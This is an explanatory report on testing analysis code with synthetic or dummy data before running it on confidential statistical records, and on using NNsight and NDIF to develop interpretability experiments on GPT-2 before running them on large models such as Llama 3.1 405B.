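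Another advantage of crude data is that nobody is likely to publish from them. If graduates in the data earn no more than people who left school at 16, every user can see that the results are meaningless. It is more tempting to publish without validation from a file that gives the same answer as the confidential data 63 per cent of the time, particularly when validation takes months.

America's DataHub, a US research consortium, held a focus group about a synthetic version of a national survey of people with new doctorates. The participants thought it could be useful for teaching, debugging, early research plans and preparing for secure access to the real data. They wanted training and agreed standards before using it for anything else. A focus group is weak evidence of what researchers in general would do, but these uses are close to what people did with the Cornell server.

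For debugging, realistic missing values matter more than accurate regressions. In every month that Stanley and Totty checked, the share of missing earnings in version 7 of the Bureau's survey file was within half a percentage point of the true share. Mostly the same kinds of people had missing values in the synthetic and confidential files. Of 16 characteristics that might predict missing monthly earnings, 14 had associations with the same sign and significance in both. A script that mishandles missing values would therefore probably go wrong on the synthetic file as well.

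An agency could copy these patterns of missing values into a synthetic file and still leave out most of the relationships that researchers want to study. The file would work well for testing code, but users would have to explore ideas through validation, which runs their code on the confidential data. This would move some of the privacy risk from the synthetic file to the results, because each exploratory run produces more output to check and release.

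The value of a realistic synthetic file therefore depends largely on how long researchers wait for results from the confidential data. A researcher might need to try twenty versions of an analysis. At the Bureau's current rate of two uploads a month, running them all on the confidential data would take about ten months, so even a synthetic file that is wrong a third of the time could save most of a year. If each run took two hours, the researcher could finish in a working week and would have much less need for an accurate file.

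## Automated systems for running submitted code on confidential data

An agency cannot return results within hours if its staff run and check every script by hand. According to sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, staff traditionally read a submitted script for commands that would list individual records, and for less obvious risks such as printing a regression's residuals (the gaps between people's actual and predicted values). They then run the script and check the output before sending it back.

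In *Automated Synthetic Data Validation*, Habib, Pires and colleagues describe the US Census Bureau's version of this work as very labour-intensive. If the number of users doubles, so does the work, and failed scripts add more. Several agencies have therefore tried to automate the runs, the checks or both.

### A validation server for tax records

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has built a prototype validation server for tax records with the Statistics of Income Division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It is for researchers who need results from real tax returns but lack clearance to see them. Tyagi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Building an Automated Validation Server Prototype* that these researchers would first have to apply for access and debug their code on a synthetic file of tax returns.

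An economist might want to know what share of their income people give to charity. The economist writes an R script, tests it on the synthetic file and uploads the script to the server. The server runs it on the confidential returns and adds random noise to the results, without any work by IRS staff. Each researcher has a privacy budget, which limits how much their results may reveal about individuals, and every additional or more precise statistic uses up some of it.

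Suppose the first answer for the highest income group is 6 per cent. The server also estimates that the noise is less than 2 percentage points nine times out of ten. This is precise enough to show that the script produces sensible figures, but not for a paper, so the economist uses some of the budget to get a more precise answer. Publishing the final figures uses a separate budget.

The noise makes small mistakes harder to find. If the script wrongly drops 100 of the 5,000 people in a group, and the noise in the count is often that large, the economist will not notice, though they would still notice if it dropped half the group. The economist therefore has to find the smaller mistakes on the synthetic file, where they can run the script as many times as they like.

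The institute built its first prototype in 2020–2021. Testers wanted more control over their budgets, a familiar language such as R or Stata, and more kinds of analysis, especially regressions. The second version, from 2022–2024, accepts R code, including code for data preparation, and supports many tables and regressions. In late 2024 it still could not use survey weights or join outside data to the tax records, so an economist could not have added each state's minimum wage, as Stanley and Totty did with the Census Bureau's survey file.

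The second version of the server uses public data in place of confidential data so that people can try it out. These trials can show whether researchers understand the server, but not how often their code would fail on real tax returns. Under the timetable in *Communicating Quality While Building a Privacy-Preserving Validation Server* (Tyagi, 2024), the team would connect the server to a secure test environment by 2026, as part of preparations for a National Secure Data Service. User testing and work on a third version would continue until 2029, so the server would still be a prototype in 2026.

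### Error messages can disclose data

Mendonca, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype*, list error messages among their unsolved problems. Researchers need the messages to debug their code, but the messages can contain confidential information. Tyagi and colleagues still listed the problem as unsolved in October 2024.

An error message can disclose confidential information even if the researcher means no harm. Suppose the file includes occupations, and the economist fits a model to half of the taxpayers and uses it to predict incomes for the rest. If the second half includes the file's only lighthouse keeper, R stops with an error that names "lighthouse keeper" as a new level of the occupation variable, and the economist learns that the data include one.

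A dishonest user could write a script that fails if anyone in a certain town earned more than $10 million. Hiding the error message would not help, because the failure itself reveals the answer. The server can add noise to an average, but even a slightly inaccurate error message would not be useful for debugging.

OpenSAFELY's rules on log files rely on trusting users and having staff to deal with breaches. An automated service with many more users can't rely on either as much. It could return only the failing line's number, but the economist would then have to guess which of the real values caused the error. Errors on the synthetic file are much easier to fix because the economist can read the whole message and look at the row that caused the error.

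### Vilhuber's container proposal

Many scripts at the Census Bureau failed for reasons unrelated to the confidential records, such as a missing file or a different software version. Vilhuber proposes using containers to find these failures before agency staff become involved.

A container, such as those OpenSAFELY runs with Docker, holds a program together with the software it needs. People start a container from a file called an image, and they build the image from a recipe, a short text file that lists what to install. Vilhuber's procedure has five steps:

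1. The agency builds an image with statistical software such as R and Stata. It publishes the image together with synthetic data and keeps a more secure version, built from almost the same recipe, for its own computers.
2. The researcher develops the analysis inside the public image, on a laptop, a university's computers or a rented machine. The researcher can add software by extending the recipe.
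3. The researcher sends the agency the recipe and the scripts. Both are plain text, so the agency can scan them for anything dangerous and does not have to accept ready-built software from outside.
4. The agency's system builds the image again and reruns the whole analysis on the synthetic data. If the rerun fails, the system returns the code to the researcher automatically.
5. If the rerun succeeds, the system replaces the synthetic files with the confidential ones and runs the same code again. The results then go to output checking.

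The fourth step would catch the script with the missing `married` column, but not the one with the typed-in cut-off of $180,000 for top earners, because that script runs without errors on the synthetic data. The test saves staff from dealing with broken code, but it doesn't show whether code that runs is correct.

An automated system also requires habits that few economists have. Vilhuber searched more than 8,000 sets of files, known as replication packages, and found a recipe for a Docker container in only 11, or 0.13 per cent. Such a system also needs a master script, which only 30 per cent had, so most of these economists would have had to reorganise their code before using the system. Code not yet prepared for publication is probably in a worse state.

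Vilhuber made the count in November 2023, and containers have since become easier to use. The American Economic Association's data editor, who checks the code behind papers in its journals, now offers a website called SIVACOR. AEA Data Editor's *Step 5* explains that authors choose their software and the site runs their code in a suitable container, so they do not have to install anything. The data editor checks the code with the same system.

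Output checking is harder to automate, and Vilhuber considers it probably the most important bottleneck in his proposal. Habib and colleagues built a trial output-checking system at the Census Bureau. The researcher fills in a form that explains what each number in the output means. A program then checks how many numbers there are, whether they need more rounding, and whether any come from too few people or too small an area.

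Some of these checks require arithmetic. If a table reports that four of the six people in a group are men, a reader can work out that at most two are women. The Bureau's minimum in this example is three, so the researcher has to remove the count of men as well, even though four is above the minimum. The program marks each check as a pass, a fail or a case for further investigation, but staff make the final decision.

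### The Bank of Portugal's working system

The Bank of Portugal already uses containers in much the way Vilhuber suggests. Its research laboratory, BPLIM, opened in 2016 to give outside researchers access to the bank's data on the Portuguese economy. Guimarães (2023) explains in *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* that the bank did not simply invite them to its offices, because few could have come and it was still worried about letting outsiders see the original records.

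Researchers instead log in to a server with no internet connection that holds perturbed versions of the confidential files, made by adding noise to the real records. Results from these files are not valid, but researchers can use them to write all their code. BPLIM's staff used to run the finished scripts on the same perturbed data to see whether they got exactly the same tables and graphs. If they did, the staff ran the scripts again on the original data. Researchers usually had their results in two or three business days, though it could take up to two weeks.

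Much of the staff's work went into the first of their two runs, so they built an application that lets researchers do that run themselves. It runs the whole analysis, and a researcher must complete this run without errors before asking for real results. The staff then only have to change the location of the data. The application also saves the scripts and a description of the software, which gives the researcher most of a replication package.

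All the server's statistical software now runs in containers, according to BPLIM's *External Server Guide*. A researcher who wants a custom set of packages sends a recipe, and the staff build the image. Most of BPLIM's users are economists, so economists can work this way despite the low figure in the replication packages.

Working on the server had drawbacks too, including the need for continuous access and possible delays, according to *BPLIM approach to accessing highly sensitive micro databases* (Sousa, Guimarães and Iglesias, 2025). BPLIM therefore added a second option, giving researchers a program that generates dummy data on their own computers. The dummy files have the same columns as the originals, cover the same periods and link to one another in the same way, but the values are random.

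BPLIM's *How to Work with Pseudo-Data* (2024) shows how staff switch a script from dummy to original data. The dummy file for 2006 is called `CB_D_2006`, with D for "dummy". In the script, the researcher must write `CB_${M1}_2006`, where `M1` is a setting that contains the letter D. Staff change the setting once, in a configuration file, and every script then opens the original data. If the researcher has typed the D directly into a script, it will try to open a dummy file that the bank does not have, and BPLIM warns that the replication will fail.

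The older option, perturbed data, is probably better than random dummy data for finding mistakes. Perturbed data start as real records, so they may still contain the real blanks and unusual categories, depending on how the bank adds the noise.

### Limiting what users can write

Statistics Canada and Statistics Norway automate the output checks as well, but they restrict the code that researchers can submit. Statistics Canada's Real Time Remote Access (RTRA) accepts SAS programs and returns tables. Norway's microdata.no has its own language.

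| | RTRA | microdata.no |
|---|---|---|
| Language | SAS without certain commands | Its own |
| Analyses | Frequencies, means, percentiles, ratios and similar | Tables, summaries, linear and logistic regression and others |
| Where users develop code | Their own computers, on dummy data | The service itself, on real records they cannot see |
| Main protection | Rounding | Noise and limits on extreme values |
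| Time to get access | About a week | Immediate at approved institutions |

RTRA users can sort and recode the data in ordinary SAS, but they must make their tables with Statistics Canada's procedures, which apply the confidentiality rules. This lets the agency return results without a person checking them. University of Toronto Libraries recommend the service for projects that are too small or too urgent for an application to a research data centre. A user can get up to 100 tables a day but cannot run regressions through the service.

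Statistics Canada's *System limitations* lists more than 50 forbidden keywords. `FIRSTOBS` and `OBS` would let a user select particular rows, and `PUT`, `PUTLOG` and `ERROR` would let a program write people's values into the log. With these keywords banned, the agency can automatically return the log, with an explanation of why a program failed, at much less risk.

RTRA also replaces every count of observations in the log with "xxxxxx". SAS normally reports how many rows each step has read, and a count of one could confirm that somebody fits a very narrow description. But these counts are also among the best clues to mistakes that don't trigger an error. If a filter meant to keep 30,000 people keeps only 300, an ordinary log shows it. An RTRA user would have to think to request a frequency table to find the mistake.

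RTRA does not allow blanks in the columns that divide a table into groups, which should help with missing values. For example, a user who wants vaccination rates by ethnicity has to decide what to do with people whose ethnicity is not recorded. The faulty vaccination script described earlier would still satisfy this rule, because it had already put those people in the "not White" group, leaving no blanks in the new column.

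Statistics Canada leaves all testing to the user but provides dummy datasets and a program that imitates RTRA on the user's computer. Only successful submissions count towards the limit of ten a day, so a user whose program fails loses little but time.

Users of microdata.no do not need dummy data, because they can run each command on the real records and immediately see a protected result. *Instant Access to Microdata*, by Heldal, Johansen and Risnes, describes the service at its launch in 2018, when it covered about 10 million people. Users had to analyse at least 1,000 people at a time, and the service changed each count by up to five. It made the same change whenever someone repeated a request, so users could not remove the noise by averaging repeated results.

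This noise also protects against users subtracting one count from another to learn about a single person. In the village where six people take a drug and five of them are under 80, the service might report nine and four, and the difference would not reveal that just one older resident takes it. Statistics Norway has since added further protections. Klungre (2025) reports in *Output SDC Measures and User Behaviour Detection in microdata.no* that the service hides small groups, gives less precise figures and scans users' scripts for signs of misuse.

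In return for quick access, researchers give up most of their usual tools. OsloMet's *Registry data from Statistics Norway* explains that researchers cannot add their own data or packages, or use R, Stata, SAS or Python. If the language lacks a method, they have to wait for the developers to add it and make sure its output is safe. But the shared language makes published work easy to repeat, because authors can print the whole script in an appendix, as examples from papers in microdata.no (2023) show.

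Seeing real results at once should help users find many errors that dummy data would hide, but the protections can conceal others. At launch, microdata.no replaced the highest and lowest 1 per cent of values for each numerical variable with the nearest remaining values. If a clerk had added an extra zero to one person's income, this would limit the effect on the average, but it would also make the highest income look believable, so the user would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The highest-paid 1 per cent would also all appear to earn the same amount.

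## NNsight and NDIF: testing an experiment locally before running it on a large model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) also runs code that researchers send from their own computers, but on large AI models rather than confidential records. Researchers use it because few of them have a machine that can hold such a model. NDIF doesn't need to check the results for secrets, because the models' developers have published the weights.

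Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, so a researcher would need eleven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights and runs on an ordinary laptop. With the NNsight library, a researcher can write an experiment for GPT-2 on the laptop and send nearly the same code to Llama on NDIF.

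### Why the service exists

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined the size of the models used in interpretability research. They took 184 papers from a recent review of the field and looked up the score of the largest open model in each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent.

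That figure is for the field in 2024, and it doesn't show why researchers chose weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to an earlier shortage of good open models and suspect that engineering explains much of the rest. A well-equipped laboratory could study models of up to about 70 billion weights. For larger models, researchers had to split the model across several machines and fit their experiment into the code that managed the split. But some people study small models because there is less in them to explain, and they might have done so even with free access to a large one.

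### What NDIF hosts, and for whom

Northeastern University develops NDIF with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models. The home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also features OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older language model GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1. Users can have other models loaded on demand, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Llama 3.1 405B is the largest model on the home page, but it dates from July 2024 and is well behind the best open models of late 2026.

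Access to NDIF is free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the computing time is for education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware.

On an ordinary university cluster, a researcher has to reserve machines and load the model's weights before starting an experiment. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this setup time grew almost in proportion to the size of the model. NDIF keeps its models loaded and shares them among many users, so an experiment may need only a fraction of a second of computing once it reaches the front of the queue.

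A failed run on NDIF should therefore waste much less time than a failed validation at the Census Bureau. NDIF can also return the full error message, since nothing in it is confidential. A stand-in saves more trouble here by catching mistakes that let the run finish than by catching those that stop it.

### From a block of code to a result

The experiment with capital cities described earlier is an example of activation patching, which means replacing an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. This version patches the vector at the country's name. On GPT-2, using NNsight's current syntax, the main part of the code is:

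```
with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    saved = model.transformer.h[4].output[:, 3].save()

with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    model.transformer.h[4].output[:, 3] = saved
    scores = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()
```

`h` is GPT-2's list of layers. Python counts from zero, so `h[4]` is the fifth layer and position 3 is the fourth token (a word or word fragment), "Italy" or "France". The first block saves the vector for "Italy". The second puts it in place of the one for "France" and saves the scores for the next token. The researcher then checks whether the score for "Rome" has risen relative to the score for "Paris".

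NNsight first collects the lines inside each `with` block and then runs them together with the model, an approach known as deferred execution. In the second block, NNsight replaces the French vector when the model finishes its fifth layer, and the sixth layer uses the new one.

The lines of code must follow the order in which the model runs its layers. Code cannot use the ninth layer's output to change the second layer in the same run, because the second layer has already run by then. To do this, a researcher has to run the model twice.

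The original version of NNsight turned the block into an intervention graph, a diagram of the researcher's calculations that a program can store and send, with one node for each operation. A link called a getter brought a value from the model into the researcher's calculations, and a link called a setter took a result back into the model. The second block above would have had a setter for the Italian vector and a getter for the scores. NNsight combined this graph with the model's own chain of calculations, and the combined graph could not contain loops.

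NNsight built the graph by running the code on placeholders, called proxies, which recorded each operation without carrying it out. An ordinary `if` or `print` in the block might therefore not work as expected. NNsight 0.5, pre-released in June 2025, removed the proxies (NDIF, 2025).

In the replacement, described in NDIF's *nnsight* documentation for version 0.6.2, NNsight copies the lines in the block and runs them as normal Python in a separate thread, which can pause while the rest of the program continues. When a line uses a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. Researchers can now use ordinary Python inside the block, which makes debugging easier. But a host can inspect a graph of known operations more easily than arbitrary code, and this difference would matter more if the weights were secret.

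To run a block on NDIF, the researcher adds `remote=True` to the `trace` line. NNsight then sends the experiment to NDIF, where it joins the queue. It runs on a copy of the model that is already loaded there, so the researcher's computer doesn't need the weights.

NNsight normally returns only the values the researcher has marked with `.save()` and discards the rest when the block ends. Anyone who forgets to save a value will probably discover this on GPT-2, but saving too much is harder to notice there. The vectors from every layer of GPT-2 take up less than 200 megabytes for a thousand five-token prompts. On Llama 3.1 405B, which has more layers and much longer vectors, a thousand such prompts would produce about 25 gigabytes. If the researcher needs only the gap between "Rome" and "Paris", it is better to calculate it inside the block and save a single number for each prompt.

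### Scan mode: the target's structure without its weights

NNsight can build the structure of Llama 3.1 405B on a laptop without downloading the weights. In scan mode, it passes fake tensors through this empty copy. They have shapes and data types but no values, so PyTorch can work out the shape of every result without calculating its values.

NDIF gives an example in which a scan of GPT-2 returns 768, the length of the model's vectors. Vultr's *Llama 3.1 405B* gives the length for that larger model as 16,384. A scan of Llama will stop with an error before the code leaves the laptop if the code tries to insert 768 numbers where Llama has 16,384, or if it refers to a module (a named part of the model) that Llama doesn't have.

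A researcher learns even less from a scan than from a run on dummy data, because dummy data contains values, such as patients' ages, and a scan uses none. If the code saves the French vector where it should have saved the Italian one, the scan still finishes normally because both vectors have the same shape. A scan can also fail on code that would run on the real model. For example, if a line applies the patch only when the score for "Paris" is above 10, it fails in the scan because the fake score has no value to compare with 10.

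### GPT-2 as a small real model

If the code saves the French vector by mistake, GPT-2's patched scores will be identical to its ordinary ones, which a scan could not show. If the code subtracts the scores in the wrong order, the score for "Rome" will appear to fall when it should rise.

A run on GPT-2 can also expose misunderstandings about NNsight itself. For example, a researcher might write an open-ended loop over several tokens as the model generates them. In version 0.6.2, code placed after such a loop never runs, so the variables it should have created are missing. The researcher can learn this in seconds on the laptop.

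However, GPT-2 has to be able to do the task. In *nnsight*, NDIF's documentation for NNsight 0.8.4, GPT-2 continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the middle of". If GPT-2 gives "Rome" about the same score as "Paris" after the French prompt, patching in the Italian vector may change very little, and the researcher can't tell whether the problem is in the code or the model. An easier task, such as repeating a word from earlier in the prompt, would test the code better.

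Running the code on GPT-2 doesn't test whether it handles Llama's module names, layers and tokens correctly. NDIF recommends developing methods at small scale and then deploying the same code at large scale, but the code will probably need some changes when the two models come from different families.

### Moving the experiment to Llama 3.1 405B

**Module names.** GPT-2's layers are in `model.transformer.h`, and Llama's are in `model.model.layers`. If the researcher forgets to change the name, the code stops immediately, as it would have in a scan.

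Code that keeps GPT-2's layer number would run on Llama but use a layer too early in the model, so the researcher has to convert the number. The experiment uses the fifth of GPT-2's 12 layers. The same relative depth in Llama's 126 layers is 5 ÷ 12 × 126 = 52.5, or about the 53rd layer, which is index 52 in Python.

An off-by-one error in counting layers also grows when the experiment moves from GPT-2 to Llama. One GPT-2 layer corresponds to 10.5 Llama layers, so a researcher who mistakes `h[4]`, the fifth layer, for the fourth will choose Llama's 42nd layer instead of its 53rd. Relative depth is only a starting point, since the two models may not do the same work at the same relative depth. Patching every tenth Llama layer would take 13 runs and show whether the 53rd is a sensible choice.

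GPT-2 splits "The capital of Italy is" into five tokens, one for each word, so "Italy" is at position 3, counting from zero. Llama's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, adds a marker at the start. This moves "Italy" to position 4 and puts "of" at position 3.

If the researcher forgets this, the code replaces the vector at "of" with an identical one. These models process text from left to right, so that vector depends only on the words up to that point, which are the same in both prompts. The scores don't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer holds no information about the country.

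Tokenizers can also split words differently. GPT-2 breaks "Eiffel" into three tokens, and another tokenizer may not. The models also number their tokens differently. GPT-2's numbers for "Rome" and "Paris" exist in Llama's larger vocabulary too, but they almost certainly stand for other tokens. The script should therefore look up both the positions and the numbers with the tokenizer of the model it is using.

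Some layers return a tensor of activations, and others return a tuple whose first element is that tensor. The researcher writes `output[0]` to get the activations from a tuple, but the same code on a plain tensor selects the first prompt in the batch.

This difference can ruin the experiment. Suppose an older script for GPT-2 used `output[0][:, 3]`, and the researcher changes the position to 4 for Llama but leaves the `[0]`. If Llama's layer returns a plain tensor, `output[0][:, 4]` selects the fifth number from every token's vector instead of the whole vector at "Italy". The code then saves six numbers instead of 16,384 and puts them into the French run. This raises no error because the same slice has the same shape in that run. Such a small change will probably have almost no effect on the scores.

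A scan would not stop here either, but the researcher could print the shape of `saved` and see a 6 where there should be 16,384. Writing `[:, 4, :]` would be safer still, because it indexes three dimensions and `output[0]` has only two, so PyTorch would stop with an error.

This has happened. Both models' code usually comes from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that Llama layers have returned tensors instead of tuples since Transformers 4.54, and that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. GPT-2 has changed as well. NDIF's documentation for NNsight 0.6.2 describes the outputs of GPT-2's layers as tuples, while the documentation for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, describes them as plain tensors.

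An experiment can go wrong even with the same model if the laptop and the server have different versions of the software. OpenSAFELY avoids this by using the same containers in both places. When NDIF moved its hosted models to NNsight 0.4 in February 2025, it told users to update their own copies before running anything remotely.

**Precision.** GPT-2 normally runs with 32-bit numbers on a laptop. Large models usually run with 16-bit numbers to save memory, and Meta published Llama 3.1 in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. For values between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. If a patch would raise the score for "Rome" from 18.27 to 18.30, both scores are rounded to 18.25 and the patch seems to do nothing. Running GPT-2 in bfloat16 first would show whether the experiment depends on differences this small.

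Code that works on a laptop can fail on NDIF because the numbers are stored in a different place. A laptop without a graphics processor keeps them all in main memory, while NDIF keeps the model on graphics processors and spreads the largest models over several. Suppose the researcher adds a vector of random noise to an activation, to compare its effect with that of the patch. PyTorch creates new vectors in main memory by default and stops with an error if the code tries to add one to a vector on a graphics processor. Neither a test with GPT-2 on the laptop nor a scan is likely to reveal this error.

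Replacing `torch.randn(768)` with `torch.randn_like(activation)` lets the same line work on models of different sizes, because the noise then has the same shape, data type and device as the activation.

Some experiments use numbers that are meaningful in only one model, such as neuron indices or the values in a steering vector. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie". Llama 3.1 405B also has neurons with those numbers, but it was trained separately, so they have no particular connection with truth. The code would still run on the larger model, but it would change three unrelated neurons.

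A steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output in some direction, has the same problem. One made for GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so it will not fit Llama and the code will stop. But Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a model from another company, both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a steering vector from one will fit the other but be meaningless there. The researcher has to find the neurons or compute the vector again on the target model.

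After the move, the first block looks like this, and the second needs the same changes:

```
with model.trace("The capital of Italy is", remote=True):
    saved = model.model.layers[52].output[:, 4].save()
```

The table shows what happens if the researcher overlooks one of the differences.

| Left over from GPT-2 | Result on Llama 3.1 405B | Does a scan of Llama reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| `transformer.h` | Stops | Yes |
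| Vector of 768 numbers | Stops | Yes |
| Adding a vector from main memory | Stops | Probably not |
| Layer number 4 | Runs, but patches near the bottom | No |
| Position 3 | Runs, but patches "of" and changes nothing | No |
| `[0]` after a layer's output | Can run and change the wrong numbers | Only if the researcher checks the shape |
| GPT-2's token numbers | Runs, but compares the wrong words | No |
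| Reliance on tiny differences in scores | Runs, but rounding may hide them | No |
| GPT-2's neuron numbers | Runs, but changes unrelated neurons | No |

Most of these problems come from choosing GPT-2 as the proxy. Llama 3.1 8B has the same module names and tokenizer as the 405B model, and its layers return the same kind of output under the same version of Transformers. Its weights take up about 16 gigabytes, too much for many laptops, but NDIF's examples run it remotely. The researcher would still have to convert the layer number, since the 8B model has 32 layers, and find the neurons again. One sensible order is to get the logic right on GPT-2, scan the 405B model to check names and shapes, and run the whole experiment on the 8B model before moving to the 405B model.

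### Tests with a known answer

The silent mistakes all produce believable scores, so the researcher needs a case where the correct scores are known beforehand. OpenSAFELY's assurance tests use invented patients for this purpose. Activation patching has two such cases, and both work on any model of this type.

In the first, the researcher patches the Italian prompt's vector for the country into the French run before the first layer. The two prompts differ only in the country, so every score should now match the Italian run. If the code patches "of" by mistake, the scores will still be the French ones.

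In the second, the researcher patches the last layer's output at the last token. The model computes its next-token scores from that vector alone, so the result should again match the Italian scores, but it will not if the leftover `[0]` is still in the code.

The scores may differ slightly because of rounding. The tests do not show whether the 53rd layer was a good choice, and because they compare complete lists of scores, they will not reveal wrong token numbers for "Rome" and "Paris" in the script. Still, they take only a few extra runs and check the code on the target model itself, whereas a researcher working on confidential patient records rarely has a real case whose answer is known exactly.

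### Standard names with nnterp

Dumas wrote nnterp, an addition to NNsight, to remove some of these differences between models. It gives the parts of each model the same names, so `model.layers_output[4]` works on more than 50 model variants, including GPT-2 and Llama. This expression always returns a plain tensor, even when the underlying layer returns a tuple.

An older library, TransformerLens, also offers uniform names, but it rewrites each model's code to do so. Someone has to write a new version for every new type of model, and that version can give slightly different numbers from the original. nnterp keeps the original code and only renames the model's parts.

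nnterp also runs a series of quick tests when it loads a model. They check, among other things, that each layer's output has the expected shape and that an intervention changes the model's output. Dumas reports that these tests caught the change from tuples to tensors on the day it came out. If nobody has tested nnterp with the installed versions of NNsight and Transformers, it displays a warning.

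Some of the tests need the model's weights, which are awkward to load for a 405-billion-weight model. NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing* explains that a user can tell nnterp not to load them, but nnterp then skips some tests. Users can also run the tests on a toy model, a much smaller model with the same architecture. A toy version of Llama computes real numbers and has Llama's structure, so testing on it can find mistakes that both a scan of Llama and a run on GPT-2 would miss. It can't show whether "Rome" gains on "Paris", because it contains no information about capitals.

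When Dumas described nnterp in November 2025, it could not yet run on NDIF, but this was planned. The class that loads models now has a `remote` setting, according to NDIF's *Documentation*.

nnterp does not choose the layer or the position. A researcher who leaves `layers_output[4]` in the script will still patch Llama near the bottom, and the uniform names may even make this easier to miss, because nothing else on the line has to change. It does help with token numbers. The researcher can give it words such as "Paris" and "London", and nnterp finds their first tokens in the current model's vocabulary, both with and without a space in front.

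### Instructions for AI coding agents

Many researchers now have an AI agent write such code, but the agent may have learned NNsight from outdated examples, so NDIF publishes instructions for agents. For version 0.6.2, NDIF described `CLAUDE.md` as a comprehensive guide to the library. In version 0.8.4, that file points the agent to separate documents for each task, and `NNsight.md` explains the library's internals. NDIF also provides installable instruction packages, called skills, for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

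The agent needs the documentation for the version of NNsight it is using. In the 0.6.2 documentation, the first example sets the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero with `output[0][:] = 0`. The 0.8.4 documentation uses `output[:] = 0` instead, because the layer now returns a plain tensor. If an agent uses the older line with the newer version, it sets only the first prompt's activations to zero. A test on GPT-2 with one prompt would still give the correct result. If the researcher then sent the experiment to NDIF with a batch of 50 prompts, the code would leave the other 49 unchanged and finish without an error. Testing with two prompts on the laptop would have shown the mistake.

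## Whether findings in small models hold in larger ones

Even after a researcher has fixed every fault in moving code from GPT-2 to Llama, the two models may give different answers, because they may not do the task in the same way. How much the proxy model's answer is worth depends on what the researcher wants to carry over. In the experiment with capital cities, this could be:

- the procedure, which is to patch one layer at a time and compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris"
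- a general finding, for example that the middle layers hold information about the country
- a particular component or direction, such as a neuron that responds to Italy or a steering vector that makes "Rome" likelier

Researchers have no accepted way to predict which findings will hold in another model. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field lacks a coherent theory of when they will. The best evidence comes from experiments that compare models directly.

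### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Some interpretability researchers look for a circuit, the small set of components that a model uses for a particular task. The components are usually attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and MLPs, which process the information at each word. Well-known early studies used GPT-2 small and a model with only two layers. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights.

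They studied how Chinchilla answers questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The model has to work out which answer is right and then give its letter. Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla and marked them in two ways, by the letter and by the text of the answer:

| Size | Correct letter | Correct text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

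Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the 7B model had learned some of the answers but could not pick the matching letters. In a second test, which needed no knowledge, the models only had to pick the option containing a given word. Again, only the 70B model did better than chance.

The 7B model would therefore have been a useless proxy for this experiment, even though it belongs to the same family. Like a GPT-2 that scores "Rome" and "Paris" about the same, it doesn't clearly favor one answer, so there is no clear difference in scores for a patch to change. Running the task first without any intervention would reveal the problem in minutes.

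Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a small network. If so, a small model that had seen more such questions could have served as a proxy.

The procedure worked well on the 70B model. Out of more than 5,000 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. Patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter in the question and copied it to the output.

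Explaining how these heads found the letter was harder. They seemed to use its position in the list, identifying B as the second item, for example. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, position explained only part of what the heads did. The methods could find the important components in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but they did not fully explain how those components worked.

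### Circuits in the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem with Chinchilla by choosing four tasks that small models can do. They looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, so they could also follow the circuits through training.

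In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components affected the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a prompt with the names swapped.

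The 70M model never learned this task, but those from 160M to 2.8B solved it in much the same way. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. The heads the researchers identified generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of the possible effect at each step, and more than 70 per cent at the last.

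The particular heads were much less stable, even within one model. In Pythia 160M, a head in an early layer began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to do the task. If a head's role can change during training, its number is very unlikely to identify the head with the same role in another model.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. The larger models' circuits included "duplicate token" heads, which respond directly to a repeated word, but the 160M circuit had none. A researcher who used the 160M circuit as a checklist for larger models would have missed these heads.

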